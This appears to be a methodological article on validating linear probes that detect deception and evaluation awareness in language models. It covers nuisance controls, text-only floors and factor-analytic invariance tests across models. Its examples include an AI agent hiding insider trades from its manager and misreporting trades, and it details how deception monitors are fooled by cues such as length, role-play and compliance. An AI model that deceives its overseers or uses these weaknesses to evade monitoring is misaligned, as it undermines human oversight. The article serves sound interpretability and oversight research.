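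Published lie probes may have a similar problem, since telling the truth usually also means complying with instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with questions where the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the answers might be "[11]" and "(13)". In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the published probes ranked the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The remaining probe ranked ordinary role-played falsehoods as more truthful than true answers. The results were similar in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, so probes in the three models could agree largely because they all track compliance.

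von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included true answers given against instructions. It reached 1.000 on the compliance test in Llama and at least 0.90 on role-played falsehoods in all three models. However, passing tests for known nuisances doesn't rule out others. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed the tests for compliance and two other nuisances almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt.

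### How the prompt shapes the direction

The wording of the prompts that define the two classes can itself be a nuisance variable. Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Researchers typically build such a probe from the difference between the class means of prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs called wrappers, and put the same task texts inside every wrapper.

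Changing the tasks barely changed the direction. Two directions from the same wrapper but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Changing the wrapper reduced the cosine to 0.37. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the directions do share something, but most of each direction depends on the wrapper. These results come from ten models in four families.

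The wrapper also determined which models seemed most aware. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the score rose with model size under 21 wrappers and fell under 15. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much more came from the interaction between model and wrapper, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the wrapper. Adding wrappers, but not tasks, can fix this. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine wrappers if the models differ as much as published results suggest. The variance estimates come from only four models, and two other model series gave different values but the same general pattern.

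The choice of instruction pair also matters for deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues argue that this is because the probes detect the intent to deceive, but the probes may instead detect the instruction. Jayabahu trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, using inserted responses that stated no value and so couldn't be lies. The probes still distinguished the instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings. Success on instruction pairs therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lying.

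Prompt format is another possible cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that probes trained on benchmark prompts largely tracked the structure of benchmark questions and failed to generalise when the format was transplanted.

### What the wording alone predicts

A classifier trained only on the text, without any activations, shows how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this classifier's score the floor. Garg built floors for several published probes from short sequences of words and letters, using the same training texts as the probes. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and a probe's normalised score is

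(probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for probes of truth and of user attributes, because nobody can estimate it there.

The floor was close to chance for most datasets in a well-known study of truth directions, but it reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements comparing two numbers. High probe accuracy on those statements is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

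The evidence is much stronger when a probe works on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. After training on the number comparisons, the text classifier got 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations right, while the probes got 97%. That gives a normalised score of (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. After training on statements about cities, the text classifier got 50% of negated translations right, while the probes got 96% to 99%.

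The results were weaker for probes of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, within the uncertainty of floors between 0.92 and 0.98. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with the relevant attribute, so the text contained many clues to it. The probes' accuracy can't show that they detect anything beyond the wording, though they may.

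Wording alone can make probes appear to succeed in several models. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports text-only AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B. Activation probes were better by only 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which transfers probes between models, finds that text alone gives AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. Successful transfer on those two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the models share more than access to the same vocabulary.

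Noël's text-only check on the standard test set for evaluation awareness had an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also compared published probe scores with those of a meaningless direction, made by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of training prompts. The published studies report the layer where the AUROC is furthest from 0.5, and with many layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will score far from 0.5 at one of them. Noël's meaningless direction reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats.

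A text classifier that scores near chance rules out only the cues it can learn. Researchers can also make the replies identical by design, as Al Zami and colleagues do for lies about what a model knows, but the prompts before those replies may still differ.

### A deception probe across three model families

Petr Nyoma's *Rift* shows how a shared cue can complicate a striking result across models. Nyoma's 48 similarities to neutral prompts are the cosines between an activation x and the same model's activations on those prompts, a₁ to a₄₈:

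code(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a₄₈))

Rotating or evenly stretching a model's activations does not change these cosines. Nyoma standardised the codes within each model, trained a probe on one model's codes and applied it to another's. Standardising removes each model's average and spread, so the test depends on how the probe ranks honest and deceptive answers, not on the units or zero points of its scores.

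The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the texts covered 24 facts. The probes transferred well between models in all six directions, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98 and a mean of 0.933. On their own, these scores look like good evidence for a deception concept shared by three model families.

But the lies came from role-play prompts, which were longer than the plain questions used for honest answers. In Nyoma's related test across languages, the honest prompts averaged 42.8 tokens and the prompts for lies 72.9. Nyoma therefore added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning the probe ranked nearly all the honest answers as more deceptive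 than the lies.

Nyoma calls the transfer partially robust to length. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, increasing the distance between its honest and deceptive codes to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. The reversal could therefore come from the filler itself. Nyoma leaves Phi-3 unresolved until someone runs a control that reads only the activations of the answer.

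This seems a fair reading, but the control has a problem in the other two models as well. Only the honest prompts contained filler, so the control replaced a difference in length with a difference in content. A better control would use honest prompts with the same length and role-play framing but ask the character to tell the truth.

Nyoma also trained probes on role-played lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The mean AUROC across model families was 0.821, so the probes don't depend entirely on the role-play template. However, Nyoma doesn't report this test with matched lengths.

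### Controls to run before testing invariance

Researchers should run these controls in every model they compare. Each nuisance effect needs to be small in each model, since invariance tests can miss an effect that is large but equal across models. Klein describes passing such checks as "necessary evidence, not construct validity", because they cover only the nuisances someone thought to name.

1. List the likely nuisances before looking at any probe scores, and label the texts for each one. For deception, the list should include at least prompt length, role-play, compliance with instructions, format and topic.
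2. Balance the training texts so that deception and each nuisance are unrelated. Include lies that comply with instructions and lies that break them, and do the same for honest answers.
3. Match prompt lengths by writing comparable prompts for both classes. If padding is unavoidable, pad both classes and try more than one kind of filler.
4. Train one classifier on the text alone and another on length alone, with the same training and test texts as the probe. Repeat this for every transfer to a new dataset.
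5. Report AUROC separately for texts where deception and the nuisance disagree, such as short lies and long honest answers. A value below 0.5 suggests that the probe follows the nuisance more than the deception.
6. Edit texts so that only the nuisance changes, and divide the average change in score by the gap between honest and deceptive texts. Compare the result with placebo edits of similar size, and have people check a sample of the edits.
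7. Build each probe with several differently worded instruction pairs and report all the results. Noël's estimate of about nine wrappers is a reasonable starting point, although it comes from evaluation awareness.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with randomly swapped labels, including the choice of layer, to find out what score a meaningless direction gets.
9. Where the same axes apply, as with different prompts for one model, report a frozen probe next to the refitted ones. If they disagree, examine the training labels before concluding that the model's representation has changed.
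10. Test the probes on honest text that resembles deception. Sühr and colleagues, in a separate 2026 paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found that published deception probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, playing a "wrong answers only" game, or reciting or translating someone else's deceptive line.

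## Testing for the same structure (configural invariance)

Four deception probes can pass all these controls and still measure different things. They may also measure one construct in model A but two in model B. Configural invariance would then fail, and a single "deception score" would make sense only in A. Researchers usually test for configural invariance with confirmatory factor analysis, which Sühr and colleagues describe as arguably the most important approach to measurement invariance.

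Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* already requires a test of this kind before claiming that a mechanism generalises across architectures. However, a classifier passes if it performs well above chance after transfer to another model, and a nuisance shared by both models could produce that result. Factor analysis uses more information because it looks at how several probes vary together.

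### From probes to implied covariances

Suppose a researcher trains four deception probes in each AI model: one on true and false statements, one on instructed lies, one on role-played lies, and one on concealed trading, where an AI agent trades on inside information and hides this from its manager. The first three resemble published probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) is a precedent for the fourth. It trains separate probes on deception that a prompt demands and deception that a model produces unprompted. The researcher then scores the same 500 texts with all the probes.

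The researcher first states which probes load on which construct (statisticians call the construct a factor). Here the hypothesis is that all four load on one. Under the measurement model, this hypothesis implies the following for any two different probes j and k in the same AI model:

Cov(x_j, x_k) = λ_j · λ_k · φ

Var(x_j) = λ_j² · φ + ψ_j

Here φ (phi) is the variance of the construct and ψ_j (psi) is the variance of probe j's error. The construct has no natural unit, so the researcher can set φ to 1. Software then searches for the loadings and error variances that bring the implied covariances as close as possible to the observed ones.

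An invented example shows what the hypothesis rules out. The table gives the correlations between the four probes' scores in two AI models.

| Pair of probes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and instructed lies | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Role-played lies and trading | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Statements and role-played lies | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Instructed lies and trading | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Statements and trading | 0.54 | 0.30 |
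| Instructed and role-played lies | 0.56 | 0.30 |

With one factor, the first two correlations in the table, the next two and the last two each multiply to the same number, the product of all four loadings. In model A all three products are 0.302, and loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce the table exactly. In model B the products are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09, so no set of loadings on a single factor can reproduce the correlations. In that model, the probes for statements and instructed lies form one group, and those for role-played lies and trading form another.

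Three products are equal if two equations hold, so the test has two degrees of freedom. Subtracting the eight parameters from the ten variances and covariances gives the same number. Two AI models analysed as independent groups have 2 + 2 = 4 degrees of freedom. Average scores add none at this stage, because each probe has its own intercept in each AI model.

Pairing the data by text raises the degrees of freedom to 15. There are now 36 variances and covariances, and 21 parameters: eight loadings, eight error variances, one correlation between the two constructs, and four covariances between the errors of matching probes. The 11 additional degrees of freedom come from the 12 pairs of non-matching probes across the two models, such as the instructed-lie probe in A and the trading probe in B. The loadings and the single correlation between the constructs must account for the covariances of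 all 12 pairs. A paired analysis can therefore reject the hypothesis even if one factor fits perfectly within each AI model.

### Measuring the fit

Real correlations never exactly match the ones the factor model implies. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures the mismatch and, for a given mismatch, grows with the number of texts N. If the factor model is correct, χ² is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom (df). With thousands of texts, even a trivial mismatch becomes statistically significant, so researchers also report other measures of fit.

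| Measure | Calculation for one group | Customary cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀), where χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline with no correlations | At least 0.95 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df · (N − 1))], or 0 if χ² is below df | At most 0.06 |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Root of the mean squared difference between observed and implied correlations, variances included | At most 0.08 |

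CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR is roughly the typical error in a correlation. Fitting one factor for model B with 500 texts gives a χ² of about 270, a CFI of 0.63, an RMSEA of 0.52 and an SRMR of 0.17, so the hypothesis fails on every measure.

The measures often disagree in less extreme cases. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) fitted the same structure to questionnaire answers that a language model had simulated for men and women. The CFI (0.954) and SRMR (0.021) were good, but the RMSEA (0.083) was not. RMSEA is particularly unreliable with few degrees of freedom. With 200 texts and 2 degrees of freedom, the RMSEA of a correct factor model exceeds 0.06 by chance about 18% of the time, compared with about 1% for 1,000 texts. Researchers who test four probes should therefore use many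 texts and look at the individual mismatches as well as the summary measures.

Researchers should also look at the loadings. A one-factor model with all loadings at zero fits four unrelated probes perfectly, because there are no correlations to explain. *Sufficiency criteria for factor variances complementing model fit criteria* proposes checking whether the factor has enough variance as well as whether the model fits.

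### Why two classes always produce a factor

Probe studies usually mix honest and deceptive texts, and this nearly guarantees a common factor. Let p be the share of deceptive texts, and let d_j be the gap between probe j's average scores on deceptive and honest texts. Each score consists of the average for its class plus a deviation from that average. With T equal to 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, the class averages of probes j and k covary by

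d_j · d_k · Var(T) = p(1 − p) · d_j · d_k

The deviations average zero within each class, so they don't covary with the class averages. They can covary with each other, and W denotes the matrix of these covariances within classes, averaged over the two classes. For all probes together, the covariance matrix is

Cov(x) = W + p(1 − p) dd′

where dd′ is the matrix with d_j · d_k in row j and column k. The second term has exactly the form of a single factor, with the gaps as loadings and p(1 − p) as the variance of the construct.

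Suppose half the texts are deceptive, each probe's classes lie three standard deviations apart (an AUROC of 0.98), and the probes are uncorrelated within each class. Every covariance between two probes is then 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 and every variance is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so all the correlations are 0.69 and one factor fits perfectly. It would fit just as well if the four probes responded to prompt length, role-play, compliance and negative sentiment, as long as all four attributes accompanied deception in the texts. The same would happen in every AI model, and a paired analysis would find a correlation of 1 between the models' constructs.

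Each class average is a point in a space with one axis per probe, and a single factor requires these points to lie on a line, as any two points do. *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors* (Lubke and Neale, 2006) gives the general rule that K distinct classes imply the same kind of covariances as K − 1 factors. A five-factor model will therefore probably fit a population of six classes well, even if no continuous attribute varies within any class.

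Published lie probes show that agreement between probes can be misleading when it comes from the difference between the classes. In one of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones as a persona such as a flat-earther. Six of the eight published probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, so pooling the true and false answers would probably produce a strong common factor. When both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and that of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe trained on true and false statements barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89. The probes had agreed in the first test partly because the prompts alone distinguished the true answers from the false ones.

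### Tests that can fail

Because each text is labeled, researchers can remove the effect of the classes by running the factor analysis separately on honest and deceptive texts. If none of the honest texts contains any deception, the construct doesn't vary among them and the probes should be uncorrelated. A strong common factor among honest texts is therefore evidence of a shared nuisance or of deception in texts labeled honest.

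A common factor among deceptive texts is better evidence, but only if the texts differ in how deceptive they are. The researcher can create these differences by, for example, writing versions of an agent's report on five trades that misdescribe anywhere from none to all five, with length and tone held constant. If the factor measures deception, it should rise with the number of false descriptions, and this rise should account for most of the correlation among probes.

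Varying the kind of deception also makes the test harder to pass, because three or more class averages need not lie on a line. Suppose trivia lies raise all four probes' average scores by 2 compared with honest texts, while concealed debts raise the first two by 1 and the last two by 3. The three averages don't lie on a line, so one factor can't explain them. Researchers should use kinds of deception that none of the probes saw in training, since a probe trained on role-played lies may score those highest just because they are familiar. The 16 types of deception on which Natarajan and colleagues compared probes would be a useful starting point.

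Changing the mix of texts is a quick check for the problem. In the example with gaps of three standard deviations, reducing the share of deceptive texts from 50% to 10% lowers every correlation from 0.69 to 0.45. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, describes a method based on the same effect. If a sample mixes two groups, indicators covary most in the subsample where the groups are most evenly mixed. The method works even without perfect labels, which helps when researchers disagree about whether a role-played falsehood is a lie.

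Another option is to compare how well statistical models with classes, factors or both fit the raw scores, which contain information that covariances lose. Lubke and Neale did this with simulated data on ten variables and usually identified the correct structure. Their success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many cases each class had. The simulated data also met all the statistical assumptions, which probe scores may not.

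### Adding probes for rival constructs

A factor can pass these tests and still measure a related construct instead of deception. To check for this, the researcher trains probes for rival constructs in each AI model and scores the same texts with them. Good candidates are fiction, because a deceptive text may be part of a story; uncertainty, because a false statement may come from a model that doesn't know the answer; and negative sentiment, because accounts of deception often sound negative. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* lists role-play framing and negative sentiment among the cues that can set off deception probes.

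Another possible explanation is that the probes track how likely the response is, which researchers can compute without a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues found that in 83% of pairs on average, the ordinary assistant's true answer was more likely under its own prompt than the persona's false answer was under the persona prompt. When they made the false answers more likely instead, the published probes' AUROCs in Llama ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. So likelihood may explain what some deception probes have in common, but it can't explain all of the probes.

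As with nuisances, the texts need to include every combination, such as honest fiction, deceptive fiction, honest business letters and deceptive business letters. The researcher then fits one factor for deception and one for each rival and checks whether every deception probe loads mainly on the deception factor.

Probes for supposedly different concepts can overlap heavily in one AI model and very little in another. *Don't Ask* trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. After the models were asked to rate their state, the correlations between different probes' scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.79, with a median absolute value of 0.15. The models' own ratings were even less specific, with a rating most strongly associated with the probe for the same concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association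 of 0.77 with the interest probe but 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the angles between probe directions instead of the probes' scores. The pattern of angles within each model can be compared across models, even though the angles between two models' directions may be meaningless. Six probes for moral concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral probes therefore share something that the other probes lack, although it may be emotional intensity rather than morality. The general pattern was similar in three models, but all three came from the same developer and had comparable training data.

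The angles between probes can't replace the factor analysis, because two probes at right angles can still have highly correlated scores if the activations vary together along both directions.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A table of correlations is the simplest first check and needs no special software. Campbell and Fiske introduced it in 1959 as the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two constructs (traits) by at least two methods. Probes for the same construct should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree less with probes for other constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two criteria to tests of language models' capabilities.

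In the invented example below, the constructs are deception and fiction. Method 1 trains a probe on responses to contrasting instructions, and method 2 trains it on texts written by people. The correlations are calculated within the honest and deceptive classes, and the texts vary in degree of deception.

| Probes compared | Relation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception 1 and deception 2 | Same construct, different methods | 0.62 | 0.24 |
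| Fiction 1 and fiction 2 | Same construct, different methods | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Deception 1 and fiction 1 | Different constructs, same method | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Deception 2 and fiction 2 | Different constructs, same method | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Deception 1 and fiction 2 | Different constructs and methods | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Deception 2 and fiction 1 | Different constructs and methods | 0.10 | 0.15 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. Correlations between measures of the same construct should be substantial, and they should exceed those between different constructs, whether the methods are the same or different. Model A meets these rules. In model B, the first deception probe correlates more strongly with both fiction probes than with the other deception probe, so it probably measures fiction. The models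 fail configural invariance because the first deception probe belongs to a different construct in each.

The rules also require each measure's reliability to be the highest value in the table. A researcher can estimate a probe's reliability by training two versions of it on separate halves of the training data and correlating their scores. If the two versions of the second deception probe correlated at only 0.3, the low value of 0.24 in model B could be due to noise.

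Differences between cases can distort this table just as they distort a factor analysis. *EviDial* (2026) used five protocols to judge whether each of nine symptoms of depression could be assessed. Correlations for the same symptom across protocols averaged 0.738, and those for different symptoms within a protocol averaged 0.309. After subtracting each participant's mean, the averages fell to 0.620 and −0.069. The positive correlation between different symptoms came from overall differences between participants, while most of the agreement on the same symptom remained.

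Correlations are also imprecise when there are few cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds such a matrix with 25 AI models as the cases. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, which is too wide to rank most of the entries. A variant design with a few dozen variants has the same problem.

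### When one AI model needs two factors

If one factor fits in model A but not in model B, the researcher should fit two factors in both. In the first invented table, the statement and instructed-lie probes would load on one factor and the role-played and trading probes on the other. This fits model B perfectly, and the two factors correlate at 0.43. In model A they correlate at 1, so the second factor adds nothing. An average over the four probes would describe one attribute in A but mix two in B, so comparing it between the models would be misleading.

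Model B's second factor could reflect the format of the training texts rather than a second kind of deception. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* found that two factors fitted a questionnaire better than one, but the factors largely separated negatively worded items from positively worded ones. In the probe example, statements and instructed lies might both use short factual sentences, while role-play and trading use long stories. The researcher can check this by training probes on instructed lies in long stories and on role-played lies in single sentences. If the probes group by length, format is the more likely explanation.

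Model A's single factor also needs checking. Two kinds of deception may appear as one factor because they always occurred together in A's texts, for example if every reply that concealed a trade also contained an outright lie. Adding replies that contain only one kind shows whether A's probes respond to both in the same way. There is some evidence that some models represent truth along several directions, so a one-factor result from a narrow set of texts deserves caution.

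If the difference remains after these checks, the researcher should give up the overall score and compare narrower constructs, with enough probes for each. A researcher with many AI models can instead continue with only those that share a structure. For example, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) fitted a four-factor structure in each country and ran the later invariance tests only on countries where the fit was acceptable. Any conclusion then covers only the groups that remain, and the researcher should report how many were dropped.

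Finding one factor in each AI model does not prove that the factors are the same. Model A's factor could be deception and model B's could be fiction, and an analysis of independent groups would not reveal this without rival probes. A paired analysis can reveal it because it estimates the correlation between the two constructs. For a concept that depends only on the text, such as the truth of a statement that both models have learned, a correlation of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the constructs differ. For lies, the same correlation could mean that the models lied on different texts, so the researcher would have to compare it with the correlation between the two models' labels.

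## Testing for the same unit (metric invariance)

If one factor fits in both AI models, the researcher can test whether a one-unit rise in deception raises each probe's score by the same amount (its loading) in both. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) explain in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* that equal loadings make covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients comparable across groups. For probes, such a coefficient might be the effect of a system prompt on the deception score.

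### Fitting with equal loadings

The researcher fits two statistical models to the same scores. In the configural model, each probe has its own loading in each AI model. In the metric model, each probe has the same loading in both AI models, but intercepts and error variances may differ. The metric model is a special case of the configural one, so it can't fit better, and the researcher checks how much worse it fits.

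With four probes and two AI models analysed as independent groups, the configural model has 4 degrees of freedom and the metric model has 7. Sharing the loadings removes four parameters but adds one, the construct's variance in the second AI model. In the configural model, the researcher sets this variance to 1 in each AI model. Once the loadings are shared, setting the variance in AI model A also sets the unit in AI model B, so the software has to estimate B's variance. The metric model therefore has 13 parameters for 20 variances and covariances. In a paired analysis, the degrees of freedom rise from 15 to 18.

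Four equal loadings thus give only three testable restrictions. To see what escapes the test, suppose every loading in B is c times the loading in A. For two different probes j and k in B:

Cov(x_jB, x_kB) = (c · λ_j) · (c · λ_k) · φ_B = λ_j · λ_k · (c² · φ_B)

If every loading in AI model B is c times the corresponding loading in A, the metric model still fits perfectly, with equal loadings and a construct variance of c² · φ_B in B. For example, if c is 0.5 and the true variance is 1, the estimated variance in B is 0.25. The researcher would conclude that deception varies less in B, when all of B's probes are actually half as sensitive. The test can only compare ratios, such as whether the loading for instructed lies is 1.5 times the loading for role-played lies in both AI models.

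Outside information can sometimes determine the common factor. If the concept depends only on the text, as the truth of a well-known statement does, the construct has the same variance in both AI models because the texts are the same. The researcher can then set the variance to 1 in both, which adds a degree of freedom and lets them test overall sensitivity. This doesn't work for lies, which may really vary more in one AI model than in the other. Reports with a known number of false descriptions could help in that case, provided each AI model represents the descriptions as false.

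For the same reason, we can't tell from the data which probe has changed. If three loadings keep their ratios to one another and the fourth halves relative to them, the scores would look the same whether the fourth probe had become half as sensitive, which is the more natural reading, or the other three had become twice as sensitive.

### How much loss of fit is too much

If the loadings are equal, moving to the metric model raises chi-square by about 3 on average, and by more than 7.8 in only 5% of samples. With thousands of texts, however, the chi-square test rejects equal loadings even when the differences are trivial, as it does when testing the factor structure.

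*Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue*, a survey study with 3,475 participants, tested equal loadings across two waves, with the same three added degrees of freedom. Chi-square rose by 33.4, which is highly significant, but CFI fell by only 0.001, and the study accepted equal loadings based on the CFI. However, its configural model already fitted badly (CFI 0.854, RMSEA 0.206), and we can conclude little from a small further loss of fit when the factor structure was wrong to begin with.

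The usual cut-offs for changes in fit come from simulations. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) added equality constraints to simulated data from two groups and compared 20 measures of fit. Researchers took from this work the rule that CFI should fall by no more than 0.01. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, ran two more simulation studies. Zercher and colleagues summarise Chen's advice as follows. For samples above 300, loadings differ if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03.

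An invented example shows how the chi-square test and the CFI rule perform with probes. All four probes start with a loading of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 in both AI models, and then one probe's scores shrink in model B. The figures are approximate and were calculated as if the two AI models were independent groups.

| Shrinkage of one probe's scores in B | Loading in B | Fall in CFI | Chi-square rejects, 500 texts per model | Chi-square rejects, 10,000 texts per model |
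|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.0003 | 9% of the time | 89% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.006 | 86% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.05 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 10,000 texts, the chi-square test usually rejects metric invariance when the models' units differ by 5%. The CFI rule accepts it when they differ by 20%, a difference that could matter to someone comparing the effects of two system prompts.

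The cut-offs are therefore only a guide, even outside probing. *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning* (Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues, 2018) shows that the false-alarm rate of a fixed cut-off varies with conditions. Published proposals for the largest acceptable fall in CFI range from 0.002 to 0.01. They are based on simulations of questionnaires answered by separate groups of people, whereas probe scores often come from two distinct classes of text and are correlated across AI models.

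In Chen's simulations, when the loadings that differed between groups all did so in the same direction, the loss of fit did not grow steadily with the number of items affected. One would expect this if the construct's variance absorbs a difference once most of the loadings share it.

Jorgensen and colleagues propose replacing the cut-offs with a permutation test. The researcher repeatedly shuffles cases between the groups and refits both statistical models to see how much fit is lost when the groups don't differ. With paired probe scores, the shuffling should swap the two AI models' scores within a text, so that each text keeps both. The permutation test controls false alarms, but in their simulations it detected real differences about as often as the chi-square test did. With thousands of texts, it would presumably detect trivial differences too.

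A better approach for large samples is to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. McNeish's *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* describes how to simulate cut-offs for a researcher's own statistical model and data. A researcher who would tolerate a 10% difference in one loading could simulate probe scores with that difference and the same pairing as the real data, then use the resulting loss of fit as the limit. The researcher should also report confidence intervals for the loading ratios, since these show the size of the difference directly.

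Zercher and colleagues instead assume that loadings are approximately equal. The analysis gives each difference between loadings a prior with a mean of zero and a small variance, such as 0.01. A variance of 0.01 puts about 95% of the differences within 0.2 of zero, which is a rather wide range for loadings near 0.8.

If one probe's loading differs between models, the researcher can let it differ, as Gareau and colleagues did, and may still be able to compare the models. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China and showed that comparisons on the same dimension can still be possible when some items work differently. By convention, at least two indicators must have equal loadings across groups, but two probes are a weak basis for comparison when only the ratio of their loadings can be tested.

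### Activations have no natural unit

Respondents in Zercher and colleagues' data answered on a scale from 1 to 6 in every country, but activations have no common scale across models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much activations vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B (a standard deviation of about 0.1) and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B (a standard deviation of about 63 to 84).

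The gap affects how researchers train probes as well as how they interpret them. Sadeghi and Becker compute their probes with a constant λ (unrelated to the loadings) that limits how far the probe adjusts for variation within each class. A λ of 1 would be 100 times the average variance in LLaMA but less than a thousandth of it in Gemma, so it would limit the adjustment much more in LLaMA. They therefore express λ as a multiple of each model's average variance.

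For the metric test itself, the overall gap is harmless. Dividing all of Gemma's activations by 700 would divide all four loadings by 700, and the construct's variance would absorb the change. Differences in scale between probes are the real problem. If a researcher multiplies the scores of one probe by k, the measurement model becomes

k · x = k · ν + (k · λ) · η + k · ε

so the loading is also k times as large. A researcher who was free to choose k separately for each probe in each AI model could make any set of loadings equal. Metric invariance is therefore meaningful only together with a rule for setting units.

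Dividing each probe's scores by their standard deviation, the obvious rule, gives results that depend on which texts are used to compute the standard deviation. The values below are for one of four probes. The raw effect is the change in score when the construct rises by one unit. The concept texts are the honest and deceptive texts used in the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 0.08 | 2.0 |
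| Standard deviation on neutral text | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation on concept texts | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Loading in neutral-text units | 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8 | 2.0 ÷ 5.0 = 0.4 |
| Loading in concept-text units | 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8 | 2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 |

Suppose the other three probes have loadings of 0.8 in both AI models, whichever unit the researcher uses. In neutral-text units, the first probe's loading is half as large in B as in A, as in the last case in the earlier table, so CFI falls by about 0.05 and the test rejects equal loadings. With the same activations and probes in concept-text units, the metric model fits perfectly.

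In neutral-text units, a loading of 0.4 means that one unit of deception moves the probe's score by 0.4 times its usual spread on ordinary text. In B, the probe may react strongly to topics or formats that vary in ordinary text but hardly vary among the concept texts. This matters to a developer who monitors ordinary traffic, because the resulting changes in score can hide deception or set off false alarms.

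If probe scores are in concept-text units and the construct has a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between the probe and the construct. Equal loadings then mean that the probe follows deception equally closely in each model among these particular texts, which is closer to equal reliability than to an equal unit.

Another weakness of concept-text units is that their size, a standard deviation, depends on how much the concept varies among the texts. For a probe with a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36, doubling the construct's standard deviation from 1 to 2 shrinks the loading in concept-text units to 0.47, although the probe hasn't changed.

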